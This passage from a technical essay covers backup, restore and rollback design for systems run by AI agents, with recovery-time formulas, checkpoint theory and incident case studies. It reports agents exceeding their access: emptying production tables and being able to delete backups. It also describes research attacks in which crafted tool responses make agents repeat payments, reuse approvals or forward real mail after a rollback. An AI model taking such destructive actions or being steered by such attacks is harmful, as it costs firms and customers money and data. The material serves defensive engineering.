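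PostgreSQL can also send the log to a second server, which keeps an almost current copy and can take over if the first server fails. This replication copies mistakes too, so a mistaken deletion usually reaches the second server within seconds. The firm can run one replica an hour behind, which gives staff an hour to disconnect it before the mistake reaches it.

### Why the outage stays long

Replaying a log takes time, so a firm with an RPO of a few seconds can still be down for hours. The restoring time is roughly

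$$R \approx R_{\text{load}} + \frac{A \times w}{s} + R_{\text{check}}$$

where $R_{\text{load}}$ is the time to load the base copy, $A$ is the age of that copy at the chosen moment, $w$ is the amount of log the database writes in an hour, $s$ is the amount it can replay in an hour, and $R_{\text{check}}$ is the time staff need to check the result.

In a sample log from AWS's support article on slow point-in-time restores, the replay took 17 minutes and, judging by the log positions, covered about 26 gigabytes. The database then restarted and was open 21 minutes after the replay began, not counting the time to load the snapshot.

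At that speed, a database that writes 20 gigabytes of log an hour and has a base copy almost a day old would need about five hours of replay. With a base copy every six hours, replay would take at most about 77 minutes. Under CDP, more frequent base copies mainly shorten the outage, while the log determines how much data is lost. AWS recommends taking extra snapshots to reduce replay.

The restored database may also be slow at first. Amazon RDS opens it before all the data has reached its disks and fetches each missing block when a query first needs it. Staff can load the important tables beforehand by scanning them, but this takes time too.

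### Young's formula

Since the 1970s, designers of long computer calculations have studied how often a program should save its progress. A calculation that runs for weeks will probably hit a hardware failure, so the program saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and resumes from the last one. Each checkpoint takes time, but if they are too far apart, a lot of work has to be redone after a failure.

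J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval in 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let $\delta$ be the time a checkpoint costs, $M$ the mean time between failures, $\tau$ the interval and $R$ the recovery time. Between one failure and the next, the program saves $M/\tau$ checkpoints. The failure then destroys half an interval of work on average, so the lost time is

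$$\frac{M}{\tau}\,\delta + \frac{\tau}{2} + R$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives $-M\delta/\tau^2 + 1/2 = 0$, and therefore

$$\tau = \sqrt{2\,\delta\,M}$$

If a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and the system fails every 30 days, the best interval between checkpoints is about 3.5 hours. If the system fails every day, the best interval is about 38 minutes. Failures are 30 times as frequent in the second case, but the interval is only about 5.5 times shorter because it is proportional to the square root of the time between failures.

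The square root also makes the interval less sensitive to errors in $M$. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) points out that $M$ can be hard to estimate for a particular system. If the estimate is four times too high, the interval is only twice too long, and the time spent on checkpoints and repeated work rises by 25%. *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016) cites a similar finding and describes a refinement by J. T. Daly that accounts for recovery time. With one failure a day and a four-hour recovery, the refinement lengthens the interval from 38 minutes to about 40.

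### Where the formula fails for agents

Young's formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that every checkpoint takes the same amount of time, and that this time is short compared with the time between failures. It also assumes that failures are detected immediately, that the latest checkpoint is good, and that the program can redo the lost work. These assumptions fit disk failures in a supercomputer quite well but often don't fit mistakes made by an agent.

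An agent's failure rate depends on what it is doing. An agent that writes reports for a month and then reorganises a database on the last day is much more dangerous on that day. A backup schedule based on its average failure rate for the month would make too many copies while it writes reports and too few while it reorganises the database.

Both sides of Young's trade-off are in machine time because a supercomputer can repeat a lost calculation. A shop can't repeat its customers' orders, so its losses have to be measured in dollars. If a copy costs $a$ dollars and an hour of lost data costs $v$ dollars, the same derivation gives $\tau = \sqrt{2aM/v}$. With \$1 a copy, \$5,000 an hour and a failure every 30 days, the shop should copy its data every 32 minutes. The 30-day figure is the weakest input, because the real failure rate for agents is unknown.

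Researchers disagree about how often to save a program's state when errors take a long time to notice. Saxena and colleagues conclude that if the delay in noticing an error is longer than the planned interval between checkpoints, the interval should grow to slightly more than the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proves that, for a standard model of random errors, the delay doesn't change the best interval. The second result is more convincing because a program that runs for two hours after an error loses those two hours however often it saves, so the delay works like extra recovery time. The formula Saxena and colleagues use rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals. When the interval is longer than the delay, the formula counts the delay as zero, which makes longer intervals look better than they are.

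Both papers recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, because the newest may already contain the error. Aupy and colleagues also found that faster checkpoints can make recovery less likely. Their example is a supercomputer that has an error about every nine hours, detects it after 18 minutes on average and keeps its last three checkpoints. If a checkpoint takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every good checkpoint during a ten-day job is about 1 in 2,600. If it takes one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes and the chance rises to one in two, because three checkpoints cover less than two hours. A firm that takes faster, more frequent snapshots therefore has to keep more of them.

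### Copies taken before risky actions

If the danger comes from particular actions, a firm could make a backup just before each one instead of on a schedule. The backup is then seconds old when something goes wrong, and staff know which action it precedes, so they don't have to search for the restore point. The firm also avoids making unnecessary backups when no such actions are taken.

Overhead used to be a strong argument against frequent backups, but it has become weaker for an agent's own working environment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated computer for an agent, that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In coding tasks, each step changed on average about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the file data. Saving a checkpoint took 11 milliseconds, while the agent was waiting for the model's next output anyway, and a rollback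 took about 2 milliseconds. Two existing sandboxes took 0.8 and 1.1 seconds per checkpoint on the same tasks. DeltaBox also skips checkpoints for steps that only read data.

If a checkpoint takes 11 milliseconds and failures happen once a day, Young's formula gives an interval of about 43 seconds between copies. An agent may take only a few actions in that time, so copying before every change isn't excessive. But a sandbox checkpoint covers only the agent's files and running programs, so it can't restore a customer database that the agent reached over the network.

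The more serious objection is that someone has to recognise the risky action first. In the Supabase case, the agent emptied 22 tables with `prisma migrate diff`, a command that sounds as if it only compares two things. Antipov passes on the advice to treat every Prisma migration command as dangerous, along with the commands for dropping and emptying tables. That rule would have caught this command, but one based on what a command appears to do, or on the agent's own judgement, probably wouldn't have, because the agent thought it was using a disposable database.

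Copying data before risky actions also doesn't help with slow damage. If an agent writes one wrong price every few minutes, no single write looks risky enough to trigger a copy. When a later action does trigger one, the copy contains all the earlier wrong prices.

A firm with a continuous log can largely avoid the choice. PostgreSQL can stop a replay at a named restore point, so a program between the agent and the database can add one to the log before each risky command. This takes almost no time or storage compared with copying a large database. If the program misses a dangerous command, staff can still restore the database to any other moment. The agent shouldn't be the one to create restore points, since it may skip one or misjudge when one is needed.

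### How a fast actor defeats the backups

Even a complete log offers little protection if the actor that causes the damage can also delete it. PocketOS lost its visible backups this way. The same thing can happen if an agent's credentials allow it to delete snapshots, stop the archiving script or shorten the retention period. A shortened retention period is easy to miss because changing it from 35 days to one looks like a routine settings change, and the system then deletes the older copies automatically.

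Backup history can also expire before anyone notices a mistake. AWS's *Backing up and restoring your Amazon RDS DB instance* gives a retention range of 1 to 35 days for automated backups. A firm can't move its continuous backups to cheaper long-term storage, because that requires a minimum retention of 90 days, according to AWS's *Continuous backups and point-in-time recovery (PITR)*. If an accountant discovers in the quarterly figures that an agent has been misfiling invoices for ten weeks, the log no longer reaches back to the first wrong entry.

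The method of Aupy and colleagues gives a rough way to choose the retention period. If a firm keeps $k$ copies at interval $\tau$ and takes a time $D$ on average to notice an error, the chance that an error outlasts all the copies is at most

$$e^{-(k-1)\,\tau/D}$$

With 48 hourly snapshots, there is up to a 14% chance that every snapshot from before a mistake will be gone by the time someone notices it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 112 snapshots. Both figures assume that the time to notice averages one day and follows an exponential distribution, in which most times are short and a few are very long.

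Spacing older copies further apart is usually cheaper than adding more hourly ones. A firm that keeps 48 hourly, 30 daily and 12 monthly copies stores 90 in total and can look back a year, while 90 hourly copies cover less than four days. Restoring everything from an older copy loses more good work, but older copies still contain the original values of wrongly edited records.

Limiting the number of versions protects less well against a fast actor than limiting their age. Suppose a document system keeps the last 100 versions of each file. A person who saves ten times a day has ten days of history. An agent that saves once a second replaces all of it in 100 seconds, so the last good version is gone before anyone has opened the file. The history is even shorter if 100 undo steps cover a whole project. It would last about 0.2 seconds at the rate of the file deletion that TechRadar reported,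 which was about 470 files a second.

Size limits have the same problem. A 100-gigabyte journal holds 100 hours of history if the database normally writes a gigabyte an hour, but only one hour if an agent rewrites 100 gigabytes in an hour. It is safer to delete versions only when they are older than a set age, with an alarm when storage runs low. This requires spare capacity because a full disk can stop the database. For example, if PostgreSQL's log files fill their disk, the database shuts down until someone frees some space, although it doesn't lose completed transactions.

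### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its computer systems to an automatic deletion. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to a field that Google's staff left blank in early 2023, when they used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund. The tool filled in a one-year term, and the system deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because the system warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

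The fund UniSuper lost access on 2 May 2024. Its online services were unavailable for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, and TechSpot dates the full restoration to 15 May.

In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said that it had duplicated its systems in two geographies and that the deletion removed both copies. Google later said the deleted environment was in two zones of a single region. The duplication did not protect against the deletion because both copies depended on the same subscription. Backups held with another provider reduced the data loss and made restoration much easier.

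TechSpot and others reported that UniSuper's backups at Google disappeared as well, but Google says that backups in its storage service, in the same region, survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery, together with third-party backup software. Google has a reputation to protect, but UniSuper's own statement links to Google's account as a clarification. It isn't clear how much of the data came from each backup source.

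If Google is right, the usual lesson about a second provider needs a small correction, because separate control mattered more than distance. The copies that survived were controlled separately from the deleted systems, and one set was in the same region as those systems. Another provider is still the surest way to get separate control, because a mistake in one company's account system can't delete data at another company. It also protects against the original provider's errors, which UniSuper had no way to prevent.

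The fund was offline for nine days even though it had good backups. It had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, along with its network and security settings, before it could use the restored data. Backing up only the data would have met a recovery point objective (RPO) but done little to help meet the recovery time objective (RTO).

### Copies that nobody can delete

Immutable storage accepts new data but prevents it from being changed or deleted until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete locked data. AWS's web console requests a bypass of the lock by default, so these users' deletions succeed. In compliance mode, no user can delete the data or shorten the period, including the root user who controls the whole account. Only compliance mode protects against an agent that has found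 an administrator's password.

The one remaining way around compliance mode is to close the AWS account itself. Keeping backups in a separate account helps, as long as the production systems hold no credentials for it. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a more isolated version that AWS also sells. The copies sit in an account that AWS owns and are always in compliance mode, with a minimum retention of seven days. If the customer's account closes, a group of approvers can still access the copies for a limited period. Customers can also share the vault with another account and restore the data there, so recovery doesn't have to wait until the damaged account is safe.

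| Arrangement | Can an agent with full control of the production account delete the copies? |
|---|---|
| Snapshots in the same account, unlocked | Yes |
| Governance mode in the same account | Yes, by using the bypass permission |
| Compliance mode in the same account | Only by closing the account |
| Compliance mode in a separate account | No, unless it also gains control of that account |
| Logically air-gapped vault | No, though access ends some time after the account closes |
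| A copy with another provider | No, unless it finds credentials for that provider |

An immutability lock protects a stored version whether it is good or bad, so if an agent corrupts the database, every later copy will be corrupted too. Locked backups can also appear deleted, because AWS responds to an ordinary delete command by reporting success and hiding the file behind a marker while keeping the locked version. An agent might then tell its owner that the backups are gone when they are all still there.

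Locks expire, so staff should extend them as soon as they suspect damage. AWS offers a legal hold, which lasts until an authorised person removes it. Without a hold, the last good copy can expire while staff are still identifying it.

Storage is fairly cheap. Boot.dev's *RDS Backups*, a lesson on a programming course site, puts backup storage for Amazon RDS at about $0.095 per gigabyte a month. At that price, an extra full copy of a 500-gigabyte database costs about $570 a year. Since November 2025, customers have been able to back up directly to the air-gapped vault without paying for a second stored copy (AWS, 2025). AWS still recommends further copies in other regions for greater resilience. A copy with another provider costs more than the storage price alone, because the firm usually pays to move the data and has to know how to run its systems from there.

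DoiT, a cloud consultancy, notes that customers can normally delete stored files to stop paying for them. They can't do that with files locked in compliance mode. If an agent mistakenly writes 10 terabytes of temporary files to storage with a one-year lock, the bill at the price above is about $11,400, and nobody can cancel it. So an agent shouldn't be able to write to the locked storage directly, and the firm should cap the retention period that any user can set.

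### Choosing the restore point

When good and bad changes are mixed, no restore point is perfect, and the newest copy is often the wrong one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved document at checkpoint A, then an experimental edit at checkpoint B. The edit fails a required check, and then the agent crashes. A system that restores the latest checkpoint would choose B. Zhang and Liu propose restoring the newest checkpoint that the current evidence supports, which is A if its approval still applies. If no checkpoint qualifies, the system should stop and ask for review.

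In Zhang and Liu's tests, an agent could restore a rejected version perfectly, repair it and finish with a valid document. A successful restore therefore doesn't prove that the starting point was sound. The method depends on good checks, which Zhang and Liu supplied in advance. A firm has to write its own, such as one that compares the day's payments with its bank statement.

For a database, the first step is to find the agent's earliest wrong change. This is much easier if the agent has its own login, because staff can then list everything it did. The replay has to stop at a precise time, because at 400 writes a second, stopping one second too late keeps 400 wrong records. A transaction ID is more exact than a time, and Crunchy Data's *Recovery Target Settings* describes a setting that stops the replay just before or just after a given transaction. According to its documentation, PostgreSQL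 has no good tools for finding the right ID, so the program that passes on the agent's commands should record the transaction ID with each command.

The best restore point is sometimes later than the first wrong change. Suppose a shop takes 40 orders a minute, and staff need two minutes to re-enter a lost order and five minutes to repair a wrong record. Moving the restore point one minute later saves 80 minutes of re-entry, so it is worthwhile if the agent spoiled fewer than 16 records in that minute. If the agent made three mistakes a minute for ten minutes and then hundreds a second, staff should restore to the end of the ten minutes and repair the 30 wrong records by hand, provided they can identify them.

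If nobody knows when the damage began, Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search. Staff test a copy from the middle of the suspect period, then repeat this in whichever half must contain the start. Finding the start to the nearest minute within a day takes at most 11 restores, or less than four hours at 20 minutes each. The search assumes that damage stays visible, so it can give the wrong time if a later job overwrites the wrong values.

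PostgreSQL supports this kind of trial and error by starting a new timeline after each recovery, so the log from one attempt doesn't overwrite the history that the next attempt needs. Its documentation also recommends copying the damaged database before replacing it, if there is space. The copy preserves evidence and the good work done after the restore point. Because this method can recover only a whole set of databases, not a single table, staff can run the restored version on a separate server at first.

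### Timing restores in tests

Backups and restores can both fail without anyone noticing. GitLab's backups did before its 2017 outage. In *RDS*, a question on an AWS support forum, Peter describes a recovery test that produced a running database containing only a small part of the data. He noticed because he looked at the contents. Checking only whether the database started would not have revealed the problem.

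The test also has to time the recovery against the RTO, because calculations leave out delays such as PocketOS's search for a surviving copy. A useful test starts timing when someone reports the damage and stops when customers can use the service at normal speed.

| Stage | What makes it slower |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the copy | Approvals, separate accounts, staff who are away |
| Choosing the restore point | A shared login, missing logs, damage that began slowly |
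| Loading the base copy | A large database, slow disks |
| Replaying the log | An old base copy, a busy period |
| Reaching normal speed | Data that loads only when a query asks for it |
| Checking the contents | No written checks |

The first row shows a drawback of isolation. Requiring several people's approval to open a vault makes it hard for an agent to misuse, but also slow to open at three in the morning. Firms should include the approvers in the test and may want a second, less protected copy for ordinary accidents.

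Replay times vary a lot, so the test should use an unfavourable moment, such as the end of a busy day just before the next base backup. It should also include settings that the log doesn't record, such as those in PostgreSQL's configuration files.

Finally, the firm should find out whether its agent can reach the backups. An engineer can log in as the agent, in a test account with the same permissions, and try to delete the copies, shorten their retention and stop the archiving script. If any of these attempts succeeds, the restore time hardly matters, because a real incident may leave nothing to restore.

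## Rolling back without causing new damage

Restoring an intact backup can still cause new damage. The restore may erase orders that customers placed after the mistake, and a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Rollbacks seem to be common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey commissioned by the software vendor Kore.ai, in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

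### The program, the data and the outside world

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that only stopped more computers from receiving it. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Many crashed again whenever they started, before they could download a corrected version, so somebody had to start each one in a repair mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed its recovery key. At an assumed 15 minutes per machine, one technician would need 250 hours to repair 1,000 machines.

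CrowdStrike rolled back the update in 78 minutes, but repairing the affected computers took days. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again ten days later. By then airlines had cancelled thousands of flights, and repairing their computers could not get those passengers to their destinations on time.

An agent's mistake affects the program, the data and the outside world. The program is the agent, including its instructions, conversation and place in the task. The data are the files and databases it has changed. The outside world is everything the organisation can't restore, such as customers' bank accounts and what people have read. Restoring only the program can make the damage worse, as Knight Capital found when it removed new code from servers that were working correctly.

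Restoring the program and the data to different moments is also dangerous. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Hermes, an agent that copies a project's files before editing them. They had it remove malicious code from a project and run a security check, which the cleaned project passed. A later step failed, and the user restored the files to their state before the clean-up. This brought back the malicious code, but the agent still had the passing result from the cleaned version, so it skipped the check and released the project.

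Wu and colleagues then ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run, and looked for five kinds of failure, several of which could occur in the same run.

| What went wrong | Runs affected, out of 1,735 |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's own system that the task needed | 1,166 (67%) |
| The checkpoint combined parts from different moments | 489 (28%) |
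| The agent relied on outside facts that had since changed | 198 (11%) |
| The agent produced a different result when it repeated the work | 1,174 (68%) |
| An outside effect remained, but the agent had no record of causing it | 40 (2%) |

The larger figures probably overstate the risk, because the researchers counted any difference that could change a task's outcome. The 2% figure probably understates the risk for business use, because most tasks involved local files or simulated environments and few sent anything to an outside service.

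One of the five systems, E2B, saves an agent's files and running programs together, and it had none of the failures in the first two rows. A firm should therefore save the agent and its files at the same moment and restore them together, although this does not undo what the agent has already done to outside systems.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Databases have long had a reliable way to undo unfinished work. A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies completely or not at all. If one fails halfway, the database restores the old values. It usually locks the data until the transaction ends so that others don't build on unfinished changes. That works for a transaction lasting milliseconds but is impractical for one that takes hours.

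Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, and called the series a saga. Each step takes effect at once and releases its locks. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction for each step, so that $C_1$ offsets $T_1$, and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

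$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

In the paper's example, a customer wants seats on several flights. If the booking program has reserved three of five seats when it has to give up, the system cancels those three by subtracting them from the current booking counts. Suppose a flight had 40 bookings, the saga added one, and other customers then added five. The compensating transaction subtracts one from the current 46, leaving 45. Restoring the old count of 40 would drop the other five customers' bookings from the count.

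Other people can see a saga's work before it finishes. An airline may tell a customer that a flight is full because a saga has taken the last seat, and if the saga gives up the seat a minute later, compensation can't bring that customer back. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept this drawback in exchange for releasing the locks early.

Compensation can also fail. The compensating program may contain a bug or need a file that no longer exists, and running it again may produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having an alternative program ready or asking a person to correct the fault. They admit that manual repair is inelegant, but it is tolerable because the saga holds no locks while it waits. The compensating programs also have to stay intact during the incident, so a firm should store them where the agent can't change them.

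arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software architects, adds another way for a hasty refund to go wrong: the original charge may go through after it. arc42 also warns against placing an irreversible step, such as a payout or an email, too early in a saga. An agent arranging a trip should reserve the refundable hotel before it buys the non-refundable flight, because it can still cancel the hotel if the flight is sold out.

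The compensations don't always have to run in reverse order. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* notes that some can run in parallel, which helps if an agent has made thousands of changes. But a program that issues thousands of compensations also works at machine speed, so it needs a cap like any other such program.

### Rewind, repair, replay

A saga needs a compensating action for every step, and a firm may not have one for a mistake it never expected. Brown and Patterson took a different approach in *Undo for Operators* (2003), which describes an email system whose administrators could undo their own mistakes. It has three stages:

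1. Rewind: restore the whole system to a moment before the damage.
2. Repair: fix whatever caused it, such as a wrong setting.
3. Replay: carry out again everything that users have asked for since then.

Suppose a faulty spam filter deletes good messages for six hours. The administrator rewinds the mail system by six hours, corrects the filter and replays the incoming mail and the users' actions. The good messages now reach users' inboxes, and users keep the folders they created during those six hours, which an ordinary restore would have lost.

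The method depends on what the log contains. A database's write-ahead log records changes to the data, so replaying all of it also reproduces the damage. Brown and Patterson's system recorded users' requests, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", and could rerun them on the repaired system with different results.

Replay takes time, and new requests keep arriving. If the system has to replay $A$ hours of requests, works at $s$ times the normal rate and queues new requests in the meantime, it catches up after

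$$\frac{A}{s-1} \text{ hours}$$

A system that can process requests at four times the normal rate needs two hours to clear a six-hour backlog, because new requests keep arriving while it works. A system that can barely handle its normal load may never catch up.

Users may also notice that a rollback has changed the record of past events. For example, someone may have already answered a message that the corrected filter would have blocked. That person will still remember the message, but the undo system can add a note explaining what happened.

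If an agent was part of the problem, replaying its actions may repeat the damage, and asking it to redo the work may produce different actions. It is safer to replay the customers' requests and leave the agent's later work for someone to review.

### A wrong price and fifty bookings

Suppose an agent that manages a hotel's prices enters $18 instead of $180 for one room type at 10:00. By the time somebody stops the agent at 10:30, the hotel has taken 50 bookings, 40 for the mispriced room type and 10 for other rooms. The hotel has charged all 50 customers and emailed them confirmations.

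| Method | The ten correct bookings | The forty bookings at $18 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the copy from 9:59 | Missing from the database | Also missing, though customers have paid |
| Compensate by correcting the price | Kept | Kept at $18 until somebody decides what to do |
| Rewind, repair, replay | Made again | Made again at $180, which the customers never accepted |

A plain restore is the worst choice. The hotel's database would show the rooms as free. The hotel could then sell them again, and two families could arrive for the same room. The hotel would also have no booking to match the first family's payment.

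Replay can also cause damage. If the booking program automatically charges the new price, it takes another $162 from each of forty customers without their consent, or $6,480 in total. The replay should keep the price each customer saw and flag the difference for a person to review. It must also skip the card charges and confirmation emails, because the cards were already charged and the emails already sent.

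Compensation is the best method here because the agent made only one wrong change. The program should check that the price is still $18 before correcting it. If a manager has already changed it to $190, writing back the intended $180 would undo the manager's work. The same problem occurred in Waghmare and Sufi's file-recovery tests when someone else had edited the file.

The hotel still has to decide what to do about the forty cheap bookings. Honouring them all costs $6,480 in lost revenue. Cancelling them means refunding only $720, but some customers may have bought flights. A reasonable compromise is to honour bookings for stays in the next few days and offer the other customers a choice between a refund and a discounted rate. None of the methods helps people who found the hotel full at 10:20 and left, because the system has no request from them to replay.

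The rewind, repair, replay approach becomes more attractive if the agent has changed thousands of prices, room descriptions and cancellation rules that affect one another. Writing a correct compensation for each change could then take longer than replaying half an hour of bookings.

### Why external effects escape a rollback

Computer scientists call this difficulty the output commit problem. Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and then crashes. If it restarts from a state saved before the payout, it has no record of the money and may pay again. The classic solution is to delay any output to the outside world until the system can recover the state that produced it, usually from a saved log. After a crash, the machine can then return to a state that includes the payout.

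This solution works for crashes, where the operator wants to get back to the moment of the last output. It doesn't help much with mistakes, because the operator wants to go back to before the wrong output, which has already been sent. The only complete protection is to hold the output until somebody has had time to find the mistake, as with the delays on deletions and payments.

A rollback can also turn a harmless action into a harmful one, because outside systems may have changed since the checkpoint. In another attack by Wu and colleagues, the coding agent Cline was testing an email forwarding rule on a disposable mailbox. It saved a checkpoint just before adding the rule, added it, and then switched to a real mailbox for a read-only check. An attacker's tool made that check fail, and the user rolled back the task. Cline returned to the point where it was about to add the rule, but the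 mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so Cline set up forwarding of real mail.

Naming the mailbox in the request would have prevented this. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend saving exact times, versions and names in checkpoints. Across their runs, they found 1,357 phrases, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning could change after a rollback.

### Payments that go out twice

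Many payment services protect against accidental repeats. The caller attaches a unique reference to each request, and if the same reference arrives again, the service returns the first result without paying twice. This works for ordinary programs that save the reference and resend the same request, but an AI agent writes its request afresh, so the service may not recognize it as a repeat.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring an agent from a checkpoint can repeat a payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a payment reference, and the bank pays. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment, generates a new reference and pays again. Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show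 two valid payments. Bob can repeat the attack, and after $n$ crashes he has $n+1$ payments.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using the coding tool Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. A duplicate payment occurred in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. Ten trials of one set-up are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere, but such problems seem widespread. The researchers found reports of repeated actions or similar faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none of the frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

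Even if the model always outputs its most likely next word, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the result.

A rollback can also make a used approval work again. In a related test, an agent received a manager's single-use approval, used it, and then went back to a checkpoint where the approval looked unused. A service that checked only whether the approval was authentic accepted it again in both trials, while one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every repeat.

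Wu and colleagues produced a double payment in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The agent made the payment and checked the receipt in a single step, and LangGraph saved its progress only after the whole step finished. Their attack made the receipt check fail after the payment had gone through. LangGraph then restarted from the last checkpoint, saved after the user approved the payment but before the agent made it, so the agent paid again under the same approval. An ordinary timeout in the receipt service could also cause a double payment, without any attacker.

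A firm can't close the gap between acting and saving a record just by changing which comes first. If the agent pays and then crashes before saving a record, it pays again. If it saves the record and then crashes before paying, it never pays. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Acting first failed in 90 cases and recording first failed in 93. The researchers caused every interruption at the worst moment, so these aren't failure rates for normal operation.

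### Recording effects and recognising repeats

A firm can close the gap by combining a record made before the action with a reference that stays the same on every attempt. Engineers call such a reference an idempotency key. For a payment, the process could work like this:

1. The firm's program, not the AI model, creates a key from the business event, such as "invoice 4471, first payment".
2. It saves the key and the payment details in a log that no rollback touches.
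3. It sends the payment with the key.
4. It adds the result to the log.

If the agent crashes between sending the payment and logging the result, the restored program finds an unfinished entry and sends the same request with the same key. The bank pays if it hasn't already, and otherwise returns the first result. The program also has to take the amount and recipient from the log, so that the model can't change them.

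The key that lets a bank recognize a repeated payment has to be kept for longer than the age of the checkpoint being restored. If a bank deletes keys after 24 hours and the firm restores a checkpoint from three days ago, the bank will treat repeats of payments more than 24 hours old as new. In that case the firm should compare its log with the bank statement before it lets the agent resume.

Some services accept no idempotency key and offer no way to check what happened. The firm then has to risk either acting twice or not acting at all. Sending a meeting reminder twice does little harm. For a payment, it is usually better to stop and ask a person, because an unpaid supplier will complain, but one paid twice may not.

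Zheng and colleagues propose a more general record for tools without reliable keys. Their design, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small AI model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action. If the call differs in substance, for example by naming a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it until somebody confirms that the new action is intended. ACRFence also warns the agent about approvals the agent has already used.

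ACRFence had not been built or tested when it was described. Its weak point is that an AI model has to judge whether a payment repeats an earlier one. Two payments of $500 to Bob could be a mistake or two months' rent, and if they are rent, treating the second as a repeat would leave a month unpaid. Payments are easier to match by a fixed key such as an invoice number, so a firm should rely on the model's judgement only when no such key is available.

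### Agents that undo their own work

An agent could also keep track of its changes and reverse them when they don't work. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of agents to repair faults in cloud systems this way. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses failed attempts. Only one agent may change the system at a time.

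STRATUS measures how bad things are with a severity score:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

Here $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ reflect their importance. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise the undo agent goes through the stack of recorded actions, newest first, and restores each affected part to its earlier state.

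In one STRATUS example, a system starts at a severity of 15, and a repair that installs a bad software version raises it to 30. Undoing the repair brings the severity back to 15, so the next attempt starts from the original fault. STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo, or replaces them. For instance, when asked to delete a file, it moves the file to backup storage.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It solved nine when it could undo and retry, three when it could retry but not undo, and two with a single attempt. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and the ability to undo plausibly explains it because a failed repair often leaves a system harder to fix. Retrying made STRATUS slower. It averaged about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with a little over a minute for single attempts, and a firm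 with a short RTO would have to allow for that.

On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of the 18 problems, but Chen and colleagues note that in eight of them it benefited from artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the failing component. Real faults are often more persistent.

The guarantee also covers only what the score measures. If a repair deletes a customer's order without triggering an alert, the severity stays the same and STRATUS keeps the change. The undo agent also can't recall messages sent outside the system. STRATUS is therefore better suited to restarting servers than to correcting bookings. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud systems, recommends that agents' actions allow rollback, but cites only STRATUS in support.

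As with an overwritten postcode, an undo depends on what the agent recorded beforehand. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model 600 tasks that involved changing an agent's own tools and settings. In 478 of them the change improved the agent, but in 197 of those (41%) the recovery plan failed when they tested it from several starting states. The basic set of undo commands could recover only 48 of these failures. A larger set, which could also restore files, network connections and the order of processing steps, could recover 191. So a firm should test the undo before it keeps the change, and the undo tools have to cover everything the agent can alter.

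After a rollback, the agent also needs to remember why it went back, or it may make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the agent's environment and recent conversation but keeps separate notes on what it tried and why it failed. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three sets of long tasks. The notes describe past attempts as history, because the agent could otherwise mistake them for facts about the restored system, as Hermes did with its security check. Records of completed payments should survive the rollback too.

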